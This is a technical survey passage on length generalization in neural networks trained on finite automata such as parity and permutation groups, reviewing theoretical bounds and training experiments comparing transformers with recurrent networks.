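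This follows from grouping the m + n states of the two automata so that two states share a group when no string of up to k symbols leads to different outputs from them. For k = 0, there are at most two groups, one for each output. Raising k by one either splits a group or changes nothing, and once a step changes nothing, no later step does either. Going from two groups to at most m + n groups takes at most m + n − 2 splits, so any difference between the two starting states appears by k = m + n − 2.

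*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) states the corresponding result for learning. If the target automaton has c states, a learner that sees the right answer for every string of up to 2c − 2 symbols and chooses the smallest automaton that fits those answers will be right at every length.

For parity, c is 2, so strings of up to two symbols are enough. There are seven of them.

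| String | empty | 0 | 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a machine with at most two states gives these answers. Its answers for the empty string and for "1" differ, so it has a starting state with output 0 and a second state with output 1. From the starting state, a 0 must keep the machine there and a 1 must move it to the second state. The answers for "10" and "11" show that, from the second state, a 0 keeps the machine there and a 1 returns it to the start. This completes the transition table, so the machine is the parity automaton.

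If we know only that the machine has at most N states, we must test all strings up to length 2 + N − 2 = N. The counter whose table stops at 75 shows that a shorter limit would not be enough. As an automaton it has 77 states, one for each count from 0 to 75 and one for all higher counts, and the shortest string on which it errs is seventy-seven 1s. There are about 3 × 10²³ strings of up to 77 symbols, and allowing for one more state doubles the number. Engineers who check a circuit or a communication protocol against its specification call this kind of problem conformance testing, and they too need an upper limit on the number of states to guarantee a result.

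Nobody has a useful limit of this kind for a trained transformer. We cannot infer one from the target's two states, because the 77-state counter would get the same test score as a two-state machine. Assuming that the transformer has only two states would mean assuming most of what the test was supposed to show. Hardware limits are too loose to help much. Even a recurrent network whose hidden state consists of 128 32-bit numbers could have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ states. A transformer stores numbers for every earlier position, so its memory grows with the input, and it need not behave like any fixed finite automaton.

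Even with a valid limit on the number of states, the strings would establish the every-length claim but not the procedure claim.

### Length bounds for transformers

Since 2025, theorists have looked for results like Moore's that use measures suited to transformers instead of the number of states. They assume that the target and the trained network both belong to some class of limited complexity. They then look for a length N such that any two members of the class that differ on some string also differ on a string of at most N symbols. A network from the class that matches the target on every string of up to N symbols must then match it on all longer strings.

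Chen and colleagues found such lengths for programs in C-RASP, the counting language that predicts fairly well when a transformer trained on an automaton will generalize to longer inputs. For programs with one layer of counting, N grows with the square of T, a measure of the size of the numbers in the program. For two layers, under further restrictions, N grows as a power of T whose exponent increases with the number of counting operations. The guarantee applies to an ideal learner that sees every string up to length N and chooses the simplest program that fits them.

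#### Replacing a long string with a short one

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, worked with idealised transformers that accept inputs of any length. Their position codes repeat with a period Δ. Any other effect of position on attention depends only on the distance between two symbols and disappears beyond τ symbols. For one layer and p bits of precision, the required length is of the order of the larger of

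2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε².

Here |Σ| is the number of input symbols, L combines the sizes of the weights in the two networks, and γ is the smallest nonzero gap between attention scores. If the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on all strings up to this length, they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε at every length.

The first term comes from rounding. The idealised network multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input length n, so a position whose score is γ below the best receives n^(−γ) times as much weight. With p bits of precision, the network rounds this factor to zero once n reaches 2^(p/γ), where the factor is 2^(−p). Attention then averages over only the highest-scoring positions. With 16 bits, this happens at 65,536 symbols for a gap of 1 and at 4.3 billion for a gap of one half. Doubling the period of the position codes multiplies the second term by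 128.

The proof replaces any long string with a short one that has nearly the same effect on both networks. Suppose attention is uniform and the position codes play no role. A string with 600 a's and 300 b's that ends in b has the same average as "aab", so each network gives the same output on both strings. If the networks agree on "aab", they therefore agree on the long string.

Parity does not allow such a replacement. The strings "01" and "0011" are both half 1s and both end in 1, but the first has an odd number of 1s and the second an even number. A network whose output depends only on such proportions cannot compute parity, so a bound for such networks guarantees nothing about a network trained on parity.

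Izzo and colleagues also proved a bound for two layers, this time with unlimited precision, in which the required length grows with the size of the weights.

#### Lengths that nobody can compute

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length N from the size of a C-RASP program with two or more layers. The result also holds for transformers that use a fixed number of bits everywhere except in attention, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length.

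The argument uses equations whose unknowns are whole numbers. For any such equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equation, and that accepts at least one string for every solution. This program differs from one that rejects every string exactly when the equation has a solution. If someone could compute N, they could run both programs on all strings up to that length to find out whether the equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich had already proved, in answering Hilbert's tenth problem, that no procedure can do this for all equations, so N cannot be computed.

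The strings can get very long even for an equation that mathematicians know how to solve. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 with y above zero is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program for this equation would reject every string shorter than 1.9 billion symbols but accept a longer one.

The program that rejects everything is equivalent to an automaton with a single state, so knowing that the target is simple does not help if the trained network could be any C-RASP program of a given size. A sufficient test length exists for each size because there are finitely many programs of that size, but this length grows with program size faster than any computable function.

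For transformers with a fixed number of bits throughout, Yang and colleagues did find a computable length. It grows exponentially with the size of the equivalent program, and they proved that in the worst case no shorter length is enough.

| Class of target and network | Sufficient length if they agree on every string up to it | Computable? |
|---|---|---|
| Automata with at most c states | 2c − 2 | yes |
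| C-RASP, one layer | of order T² | yes |
| C-RASP, two layers, with restrictions | a power of T | yes |
| C-RASP, two or more layers, no restrictions | finite for each program size | no |
| Transformers with a fixed number of bits throughout | exponential in program size | yes |

All these guarantees require agreement on every string up to the stated length, which no ordinary test can establish. But the negative result concerns guarantees for a whole class, so a particular network may still do well on longer inputs. Yang and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which networks trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit numbers, regardless of network size, but networks trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones. Adding training examples beyond a certain number made little difference.

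### A few long strings or many short ones

The October 2026 paper *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* drops the requirement that the network see every string. It covers transformers with fixed precision and no positional encodings, and derives the error rate on long strings from the number and length of the training strings.

One of its tasks is to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. The automaton's state is the set of letters seen so far, which can only grow. On a string of fewer than 15 letters the answer is always "no", so a network that always outputs "no" is right on all of them. Only three in a million random 15-letter strings contain the whole alphabet, so a training set of a hundred thousand would probably include none. At 75 letters, about 92 percent do, which makes informative examples about 300,000 times as common.

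The general result rests on the same idea. Under the paper's assumptions, one can describe the comparison between network and target as an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Let C be the largest number of moves between states that this automaton can make before it stops changing. From any state that is not final, at least one of the |Σ| symbols leads to a new state, so a random symbol causes a move with probability at least 1/|Σ|. The share of random strings of length K that reach a final state is therefore at least

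a(K) = the probability of C or more successes in K trials, each with probability 1/|Σ|.

If the network matches the target on N random training strings of up to K symbols, then with high probability its error rate at any greater length is at most a constant divided by N · a(K). The constant depends on the numerical precision and the sizes of the network and the target. For two symbols and C = 10, the formula gives these values.

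| Length K | a(K) | Symbols of training data per informative string |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 10,240 |
| 20 | 58.8% | 34 |
| 30 | 97.9% | 31 |
| 40 | 99.97% | 40 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 cuts the amount of data needed by a factor of 300. Beyond length 30, almost every string is informative, so extra length only adds computation. Below length 10, a(K) is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of strings.

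According to a related result in the paper, if K is large enough compared with C and the error rate on random strings of up to K symbols is at most ε, then the error rate on random strings of any greater length is below 3ε. In the example with C = 10, suppose a network has passed 1,000 tests, so that ε is 0.3 percent. The required K is then 57 symbols, and the error rate at every greater length is below 0.9 percent. The in-distribution score would in this case support a claim about random strings of every length, with the same 95 percent confidence as the score itself, but it would not guarantee a correct answer on every individual string.

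C is hard to determine. Like the number of states in Moore's result, it depends on the trained network as well as the target. The paper gives formulas that bound C, and proves that any such bound must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers and to the number of different values the network's arithmetic can represent. A 32-bit number can take over four billion values. The formulas therefore show how the required length grows, but do not give a length that is usable in practice.

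The theorem also assumes an ideal learner, for example one that tries random weights until it finds some that fit all the training strings. To see whether ordinary training behaves the same way, the researchers trained 32-bit transformers on three families of tasks, kept the runs with perfect training accuracy, and tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. Longer training strings reduced the number of strings needed, often by enough to lower the total amount of data. Harder targets needed longer strings.

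This theory does not cover parity, the flip-flop or the permutation tasks, because their automata keep returning to earlier states. For these tasks, it gives no training length at which a perfect score would guarantee correct answers on longer inputs.

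## Training experiments in which equal scores hide different behaviour

For parity, the flip-flop and the permutation tasks, only experiments can show how a trained network behaves on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Several later studies build on the experiments that Liu and colleagues published in 2022.

### Nineteen automata at length 100

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on 19 automata. Seven were counters, from modulo 2 (parity) to modulo 8, and two more consisted of two and three separate parity bits, respectively. Two were versions of the car on a circular road, with three and four stations. Another five were the permutation tasks A₄, S₄, A₅ and S₅ and the eight-state quaternion group, which is harder to split into counters than the car. The last three were corridors of four and nine cells and a task that required matching two kinds of brackets, nested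 up to four deep.

Each network had between 1 and 16 layers. It read random sequences of 100 symbols and was trained to predict the state after every symbol. Every batch contained new sequences, so there was no fixed training set to overfit. The main text gives one million training sequences, but the appendix lists up to five million for some tasks. Each automaton and depth had 20 runs, scored on 2,048 new sequences. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best run, then the median run.

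| Automaton | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of nine cells | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Parity | 100 / 80.9 | 99.7 / 84.9 | 100 / 86.4 | 100 / 99.3 |
| A₅ | 46.7 / 30.5 | 100 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| S₄ | 27.1 / 22.9 | 72.5 / 43.6 | 98.7 / 88.1 | 99.9 / 97.8 |
| S₅ | 19.7 / 16.5 | 51.8 / 37.6 | 97.2 / 91.3 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

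On S₅, the best run first passed 99 percent accuracy at 13 layers, and the median run at 16. At 16 layers, the median run passed 99 percent on only 13 of the 19 automata. Adding layers sometimes lowered accuracy. On three separate parity bits, the best run reached 100 percent with 9 layers but only 80.6 percent with 16. Training was also unstable, and a run could lose accuracy temporarily and still succeed.

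Liu and colleagues reported the best runs because they wanted to know whether training can find a shortcut at all. Selecting the best runs is also reasonable for studying what a high score implies, because only high-scoring networks are relevant. But it would misrepresent what training usually produces.

These percentages measure accuracy per position, not per sequence. At 99.9 percent, a network makes an average of one mistake per ten sequences. The share of sequences containing a mistake can range from 0.1 percent, if the mistakes cluster, to 10 percent, if they are spread out. The 3/n rule requires a test with no errors, so it does not apply to the near-perfect score on S₅.

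The number of layers networks needed to learn a task is a poor guide to the number needed to compute it. Seven layers are enough to process 100 symbols of S₅ by pairwise composition, but the best seven-layer network scored 32.8 percent. Networks needed ten layers to pass 99 percent on A₄ but only seven on A₅, which contains A₄. Liu and colleagues suggest that A₅ may be easier to learn because each of its labels identifies one of 60 states instead of one of 12, which gives the network more information.

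### Parity at unfamiliar counts and lengths

Liu and colleagues trained on sequences of 40 symbols, rather than 100, for the tests on unfamiliar inputs. The tests at other lengths covered only four automata: parity, bracket matching, the corridor of nine cells and one that recognises repetitions of "abab". The evidence that models fail on longer inputs is therefore narrower than the evidence that they succeed at the training length.

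Some of the parity tests kept the length at 40 but changed the share of 1s, which had been 50 percent in training. Accuracy fell steeply as the share moved towards 5 or 95 percent. Grouped by number of 1s, sequences further from the training average of 20 had lower accuracy. This fits a network that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd or even.

Low counts caused more errors than high ones. About one training sequence in five has a count of eight at position 16, but only one in 14,000 does at position 40. A network can therefore learn to associate a count of eight with early positions. A count of 32 is just as rare at position 40, but it cannot occur before position 32, so the network cannot learn to associate it with early positions. Liu and colleagues offer this kind of explanation, and one of their experiments supports it. When they added random shifts to the position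 codes during training, so that each count occurred with many different codes, accuracy at low counts improved significantly.

In tests on sequences of up to 128 symbols, accuracy dropped sharply beyond length 40. One possible cause is that positions 41 to 128 have codes the network never saw in training. The random shifts went up to 400, so they exposed the network to all of those codes. With them, length generalization improved a great deal but remained imperfect, and removing the position codes altogether had a similar effect. Unfamiliar positions are therefore a large part of the problem but not all of it. For parity, the obvious candidate for the rest is unfamiliar counts, because no training sequence contained more than forty 1s, whereas almost every random sequence of 128 symbols does.

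### What the LSTM and the scratchpad show

An LSTM trained on sequences from the same distribution made no errors at any tested length or share of 1s, so the training data alone do not explain the failures. Sequences of 40 symbols do not determine the correct answer at symbol 41, because a machine that reverses all its answers from that point on fits them equally well. But the data were sufficient for a learner with a suitable bias, meaning a tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit the data over others.

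That bias arises because an LSTM applies the same update at symbol 41 as at symbol 40. To behave differently after symbol 40, it would have to track position in its hidden state, and doing so would not lower its training loss. A transformer with position codes, by contrast, receives the position in its input.

The comparison does not isolate this difference, because the networks also differed in size, batch size and learning rate. The LSTM had one layer and a hidden state of 128 numbers, and the transformers were much larger. The LSTM's success also does not establish that it runs the intended algorithm.

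In a second control, Liu and colleagues kept the transformer but gave it a scratchpad. During training, each symbol in the input was followed by the correct state. At test time, the network generated each state itself and received it as input before the next symbol. Ordinary training already supplied every state as a target, so the scratchpad added no new information about the automaton and only made the previous state available as an input.

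The scratchpad alone did not improve length generalization, because a network can still compute each answer from all the symbols without using the written states. The researchers therefore added a recency bias, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance and makes it hard to use anything but the latest symbol and state. With both changes, the transformer was correct at every tested length. However, it needed one pass through the network per symbol, so it lost the speed of a shortcut.

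Together, the two controls make it hard to attribute the failure to missing information or to the transformer architecture itself. More than one computation fits the training data, and the failure depends on which one the model learns.

Another experiment used an automaton that marks every completed repetition of "abab". In one version of the task, taken from earlier work by Bhattamishra and colleagues, every input was "abababab…", so the right answer was always 1 at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on, and 0 elsewhere. The transformers scored 100 percent, but a network can do this using only the position codes. In a second version, half of the inputs were random strings of a's and b's. The transformers again scored 100 percent, and this time they must have used the symbols.

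### Fifteen tasks and 20,910 networks

Four automata provide only weak support for a general claim. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, using sequences of 1 to 40 symbols, and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. Four of the tasks require only a finite automaton. The table shows the average accuracy over the longer lengths, in percent.

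| Task | Guessing | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the first and last symbols equal? | 50 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 50 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Moving around a circle of five places | 20 | 61.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Simple modular arithmetic | 20 | 24.2 | 100 | 100 |

Each figure is the best result from ten random seeds and, for the transformers, from five options for position encoding, including none. An unlucky run or a poor choice of encoding therefore cannot explain the parity result. Training on a range of lengths instead of a single length did not solve the problem either.

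Delétang and colleagues corrected each network only on its final answer, not after every symbol, and their comparison covers only the longer lengths. The figures are strong evidence that transformers trained this way do not extend parity to longer inputs, but they do not show that each failing network had first mastered parity up to length 40. Delétang and colleagues call the successes strong evidence that those networks learned the "correct" algorithm, but concede that they cannot claim success at arbitrary lengths without extracting the automata from the networks.

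### Programs that write out every step

Sun (2025), in *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation*, studied a task closer to what language models do in practice. The network reads a short Python program with its inputs and writes what happens at each step, such as which line runs and which variable changes. Each step is trivial, like adding 1 to a number or comparing two values. An answer counts as correct only if every step is right.

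The transformers had about 154 million parameters and trained on programs of 5 to 40 lines, with traces of up to 103 steps. The longer tests still fit in the 4,096-token window used in training. Sun compared ten designs with ten seeds each. The table shows the average accuracy of four designs, in percent.

| Design | New programs of familiar size | Longer lists | Traces of 172–300 steps | Programs of 41–60 lines |
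|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position codes | 99.0 | 90.3 | 14.2 | 46.5 |
| Recency bias in half of the attention heads | 98.3 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 57.4 |
| No position codes, with mixing of neighbouring tokens | 100.0 | 58.0 | 35.3 | 64.8 |
| No position codes, with sparse attention | 99.1 | 41.6 | 27.1 | 49.5 |

Some decline is inevitable because a longer trace offers more chances to make a mistake, but this effect is small. For the design without position codes, 99.0 percent accuracy on traces of about 97 steps corresponds to an error rate of roughly 0.01 percent per step. At that rate, about 97.6 percent of traces with 236 steps would be right, but only 14.2 percent were. This implies an error rate of about 0.8 percent per step in the longer traces, some 80 times higher, even though the steps were no harder. These estimates use the midpoints of the ranges and treat errors as independent.

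The in-distribution scores did not show how much the designs would differ on longer inputs. The design that mixes neighbouring tokens had the highest score on familiar programs, but it did much worse than the first design on longer lists and much better on longer programs. The design with a recency bias in half its heads scored slightly lower than the others on familiar programs but was the only one of the ten to exceed 40 percent on the longest traces. As in the scratchpad experiment on parity, writing out each step was not enough.

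### When transformers fail at the training length too

Some later results seem to contradict the claim that transformers master S₅ at the training length. Zhang and Li also trained on sequences of 100 symbols and corrected the network after each symbol. On S₅, their transformers gave the exact state at most 1.7 percent of the time between positions 17 and 100, which is little better than guessing among the permutations of the right parity.

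Depth explains most of the disagreement. Zhang and Li's networks had three or four layers, and Liu and colleagues' networks also failed at these depths, with best scores of 14.6 and 19.7 percent. Liu and colleagues' scores look better partly because they include the early positions. A network that is correct on the first 18 of 100 symbols and then guesses among the 60 permutations of the right parity would score 18 + 82/60, or 19.4 percent. Longer training does not make up for missing layers, at least on S₄, where one network that Zhang and Li trained for five million updates was at least 75 percent accurate only up to the ninth symbol.

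The inputs also differed. Zhang and Li drew each symbol from all 120 permutations in S₅, while Liu and colleagues used eight. Neither study varied the number of permutations in a way that shows how much it matters for S₅.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports another failure at lengths seen in training. Each example in its test suite, StateBench, lists assignments to between 2 and 16 variables and then gives their final values. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained directly on lists of 8 to 256 assignments, did not fully learn the hardest type of list, in which variables swap values.

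This task is harder in two ways than the one set by Liu and colleagues. Sixteen variables can exchange their contents in about 2 × 10¹³ ways, compared with 120 for five objects. The training text also gives the values only at the end, whereas Liu and colleagues supplied the state after every symbol. In a separate experiment on S₅, they revealed each state only with a certain probability. The transformers' accuracy fell considerably when they revealed few states, while an LSTM remained accurate.

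A near-perfect score on S₅ is thus possible but far from typical. In the original experiments, about half of the 16-layer runs achieved it when trained with a correction after every symbol, and no run with 12 layers or fewer did. Shallow networks usually fail on S₅ even at the training length, so they have no high score to misinterpret. On parity, however, the best two-layer run scored 99.8 percent, so a shallow network can have an excellent score at the training length and still fail on longer inputs.

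### Different runs with the same score

Even networks with the same design and training data can behave differently on inputs longer than those they were trained on. The clearest evidence comes from addition, which is partly an automaton task. If the digits come in reverse order, starting with the ones, each digit of the sum depends on two input digits and a carry of 0 or 1.

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits. They marked matching digits with the same letter and used position codes that suit longer inputs. Ten runs had the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten were perfect on new problems of the lengths seen in training. On 100-digit numbers, the best run was right more than 98 percent of the time, but others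 did much worse, and at least two had an accuracy near zero.

They combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the training data. The order alone could make a large difference, although some starting weights gave good results with almost any order. Accuracy on long numbers also fluctuated within a single run, so the result also depended on when training stopped.

*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) again used addition in reverse order as the main task, now with up to 16 digits. The networks were also trained on two related tasks, adding without carrying and finding only the carries, with up to 32 digits. This training carried over to full addition of 17 to 32 digits in only some of the five runs. All five runs used the same data, so the difference must come from the starting weights. Accuracy up to 16 digits rose quickly and stayed stable, while accuracy on the longer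 problems kept fluctuating.

These experiments mainly concern finding the right digits, and less updating a state. Zhou and colleagues found that errors were about equally common with and without a carry. But something similar happens with automata. The flip-flop transformers' error rates on sparse strings varied with the random seed. The choice of position codes can have the same effect. For the nine-cell corridor, Liu and colleagues compared sine-wave codes with codes that grow with the position. The two kinds of network were about equally accurate at length 40, but the networks with sine-wave codes were significantly worse at length 80.

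Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce networks that score equally well on in-distribution inputs but behave differently on other inputs. A good result on long inputs then applies only to the network tested, and a retrained network with the same in-distribution score has to be tested on long inputs again. A best-of-ten result, such as the one for 100-digit addition, shows only that the procedure can produce a network that generalizes to longer inputs.

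### Where recurrent networks fail

Recurrent networks do better than transformers in most of these comparisons, but they don't always succeed. Zhang and Li trained three GRUs, which are similar to LSTMs, on S₅, and only two learned to track the exact state in the time allowed. Delétang and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly at greater lengths even on some tasks they count as solved, and they suspect that small numerical errors add up. Chung and colleagues have since shown how such errors accumulate in affine recurrent networks.

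StateBench extends the comparison to 64,000 assignments, 250 times the longest training example. Besides transformers, the researchers trained two versions of Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design. The table shows how far accuracy held up.

| Network | Constants and overwritten variables | Swapped variables |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position codes | up to the training length | not fully learned at training lengths |
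| Transformer with rotary position codes | up to about 10 times the training length | not fully learned at training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | up to 64,000 assignments | up to the training length |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | up to 64,000 assignments | up to about 10 times the training length |

In the last column, both versions of Gated DeltaNet performed the task perfectly at the training lengths. They differ in how strongly one symbol can change the hidden state, a table of numbers. At each step, the network multiplies this table by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and k is a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1, and then adds new content.

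Suppose the table holds two values, a and b, and k is (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the multiplication swaps the values, turning (a, b) into (b, a). With β = 1, both values become (a + b)/2, and the difference between them is lost. If β can't exceed 1, a single step of this kind can't swap two values, so the network must have learned some other computation that worked at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs.

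The version that can swap is still vulnerable to small errors. If training leaves β at 1.99, each swap shrinks the difference between the two values by 1 percent. After 256 swaps, 7.6 percent of the difference remains, which may be enough to tell the values apart, but after 2,560 swaps, less than a hundred-billionth remains. A network with this defect would be right at every training length and fail by about ten times the longest of them.

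The StateBench experiments do not show whether this happened, and one result counts against treating drift as a general limit for such networks. On a third type of task, in which variables are counters that increase by a given amount and restart after reaching a maximum, both versions of Gated DeltaNet remained accurate up to 64,000 assignments.

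## Sharper tests that stay within familiar lengths

Testing a network on longer inputs is the direct way to find out whether it generalizes to them, but a tester may not have the correct answers for such inputs, or may not know how long the inputs will be in use. Tests at familiar lengths would therefore help if they could reveal a shortcut that average accuracy hides. If a shortcut gives the right answer for every input at those lengths, no test of the finished network's outputs there can expose it. But a tester can search for inputs on which a less accurate shortcut fails, or study how networks of that kind learn the task.

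### Accuracy by position

Zhang and Li measured accuracy separately at each position of their 100-symbol sequences. One of their tasks was A₄, the 12 even rearrangements of four objects, which fall into three classes.

| Class | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 0 | ABCD, BADC, CDAB, DCBA |
| 1 | BCAD, CBDA, ADBC, DACB |
| 2 | CABD, ACDB, BDCA, DBAC |

Each input symbol is one of the same 12 rearrangements. The state's class is a counter modulo 3. Each symbol adds its own class number to the counter, so the order of the symbols does not affect the final class. For example, starting from class 0, symbols from classes 1, 2 and 2 move the state to classes 1, 0 and 2 in turn.

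A four-layer transformer trained on this task gave the exact state only for a short stretch at the start. From symbol 17 to symbol 100, its answer was in the right class 99.96 percent of the time but was the exact state only 24.98 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the four members of the right class would give 99.96/4, or 24.99 percent. The output probabilities also fit this explanation, since the network put only 0.05 percent of the probability outside the right class and divided the rest almost evenly among its four members. Tracking the class of the state but not the state itself is called quotient tracking. On a counter modulo 8, where every class has a single member, the same design reached 99.3 percent accuracy.

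Class size also predicts accuracy on other tasks. The last two columns give the percentage of answers in the right class that are exact.

| Automaton | States | States per class | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road with four stations | 8 | 2 | 50.0 | 49.95–50.05 |
| S₃ | 6 | 3 | 33.3 | 33.32–33.39 |
| A₄ | 12 | 4 | 25.0 | 25.00–25.02 |
| S₄ | 24 | 12 | 8.3 | 8.30–8.36 |
| S₅ | 120 | 60 | 1.7 | 1.65–1.66 |

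Accuracy depends on the size of the classes, not on the number of states or classes. S₃ has fewer states than the car but larger classes, and its accuracy is lower. SL(2,3), a 24-state automaton, has three classes like A₄, but each contains eight states, and its accuracy is 12.5 percent.

#### Shuffling the symbols

If a network tracks only a count, the order of the symbols should not affect its output. Zhang and Li shuffled the earlier symbols in a sequence and compared the output probabilities before and after. In 28 runs on seven tasks, the probabilities changed little beyond the opening stretch of the sequence.

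They also proved that, for sequences of three or more symbols, the class is the most that anyone can recover on every input without knowing the order. A network that ignores order might still do better than chance within the class, because some collections of symbols favour one member over another. If each class has f members and all symbols are equally likely, however, its best possible accuracy after t symbols exceeds 1/f by at most

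(1 − 1/f) · √((t + 3) / 2^(t+1)).

For A₄ at symbol 17, this is 0.66 percentage points, and Zhang and Li directly estimate it at only about 0.02. The transformer's 24.98 percent is therefore almost exactly what the best network that ignores order would score.

Some quotients do depend on order. Zhang and Li trained a different type of transformer on S₄, using only odd permutations as symbols. One network tracked six classes of four states each, and a count cannot determine the class. The network gave the right class almost every time up to symbol 20, but only 72 percent of the time at symbol 100. Shuffling the symbols would change its answers, even though the network does not track the exact state.

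An overall accuracy near 25 percent is enough to refute the training-length claim for A₄. The breakdown by position and class also describes what the network computes instead, and it counts against the procedure claim because the intended algorithm needs the order of the symbols. The breakdown is most useful when a task requires less than the exact state. If a test scored only the class, the same network would get 99.96 percent from symbol 17 onwards, and that score would not reveal that it confuses the four members. An exact shortcut, such as pairwise composition with enough layers, makes no errors at any position, so there are no errors to break down.

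#### One hundred identical symbols

The pattern of errors can also expose a defect in a network with a high score. On the counter modulo 8, accuracy fell to 88.9 percent at the second symbol. Zhang and Li tested three trained networks on all 64 pairs of opening symbols. Every network was wrong on the seven pairs that repeat a nonzero symbol and right on the other 57.

The networks' design causes this. They use rotary position codes, which affect only the attention weights, and the input has no start marker. If all the symbols so far are the same, attention averages identical numbers, so the weights don't affect the result. The output after "1, 1" must therefore equal the output after "1".

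The same reasoning applies to one hundred 1s in a row. A network that correctly outputs 1 after the first symbol must output 1 at every later position. That output is correct only at positions 1, 9, 17 and so on up to 97, so the network scores 13 percent on this sequence, although it averages over 99 percent from symbol 17 onwards on random sequences. A random test would practically never contain such a sequence, but a tester who knew the design could predict the failure and confirm it without going beyond the training length.

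### Partial knowledge in recurrent networks

Zhang and Li also trained LSTMs and GRUs, with about as many parameters as the transformers, on A₅ and S₅. The states of A₅ do not divide into classes that behave like a counter, or into any smaller group. All six networks trained on A₅ at suitable learning rates nevertheless passed through a stage in which about a third of their answers were exact. During this stage, the answers had two of the five objects in the right places but did not distinguish between the three possible arrangements of the others. (There are three because the whole permutation must be even.)

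The GRUs trained on S₅ went through several such stages. At first they got only the parity right, which leaves 60 possible states. Later they also placed one object correctly, which leaves 12 states, and then two objects, which leaves 3. At each stage, the share of exact answers was close to one divided by the number of states left.

Tracking the place of one object suits a network that updates its state step by step. In the fairground game, the ball's next place depends only on its present place and the next swap. Tracking one object does not suit a network that processes two halves of the input separately and then combines the results. Suppose the network summarises the second half only by where it takes a ball that starts at place 1. If the first half leaves the ball at place 3, the summary does not determine where the ball ends up.

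Zhang and Li proved a general version of this. If the summaries of separate stretches determine the summary of the whole, the classes must form a quotient, like parity or the three classes of A₄. Step-by-step updating also allows other classes, such as those defined by the positions of two objects. The stages of the recurrent networks are therefore evidence of step-by-step updating, but not proof, because a network might not follow either scheme exactly.

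The ordinary transformers showed no such stages. Zhang and Li examined five four-layer transformers at 7,430 points in total during training on S₅ and found no partial classes other than parity. They found a stage like those in the recurrent networks when they trained a transformer on S₄ with added feedback from each position to the next. It appeared with only one of three random seeds, but reappeared when they repeated training with that seed.

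#### Swapping part of the hidden state

The outputs alone do not show whether the recurrent networks carry these classes forward in their hidden states. Zhang and Li checked this on the six A₅ networks during the two-object stage. They ran a network on two sequences up to symbol 50, copied part of the hidden state from the first run into the second, and continued the second run on its remaining 50 symbols.

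The copied part covered only three directions in four of the networks and seven in the other two, while a hidden state has several hundred numbers. Even so, 90.0 to 99.9 percent of the later answers had the two objects where they would be if the first sequence had continued with the second sequence's symbols. When Zhang and Li copied everything except those directions, 89.1 to 99.9 percent of the answers still followed the second sequence.

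In the four networks with three directions, the average hidden states for the 20 classes lie almost exactly at the 20 corners of a regular dodecahedron. Each input symbol permutes the classes, and a rotation of the dodecahedron closely reproduces this permutation. Individual hidden states scatter around the averages and follow the rotations less precisely.

This is better evidence for the procedure claim than any accuracy score, but it concerns two objects at one stage of training, while the full claim is about the exact state in the finished network. It also does not settle the every-length claim, because the swaps extend over only 50 symbols and a hidden state that drifts slightly with each update would pass them. Testers also can't count on seeing such stages. At a higher learning rate, three GRUs ended at 3.4 to 3.6 percent accuracy on A₅ without going through one.

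### How much data different lengths share

If a network applies the same update at every step, training on short sequences also helps it with long ones. If it has a separate solution for each length, it must learn each solution from its own examples. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, turned this difference into a measurement. Let N_n be the smallest number of training sequences with which a network learns a task at length n alone, and let N_joint be the smallest number with which it learns all lengths from 2 to L together. The sharing factor is

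κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint.

If κ is 5, learning the lengths separately takes five times as much data as learning them together. If κ is near 1, both take about the same amount, and if it is below 1, learning them together takes more.

To find each N, Ebrahimi and colleagues searched over up to 20 training set sizes. A size counted as sufficient if at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates with five random seeds each) got every validation sequence right. Their main task for κ was addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 10. They trained some networks to give only the final sum, some to give the running sum after each symbol, and some to use a chain of thought, writing out all the running sums after reading the whole input.

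| Training format | Transformer | LSTM and bilinear recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Final sum only | κ near or below 1 | κ far above 1 |
| Sum after every symbol | κ near or below 1 | κ far above 1 |
| Chain of thought | κ = 0.28 | κ near 1 |

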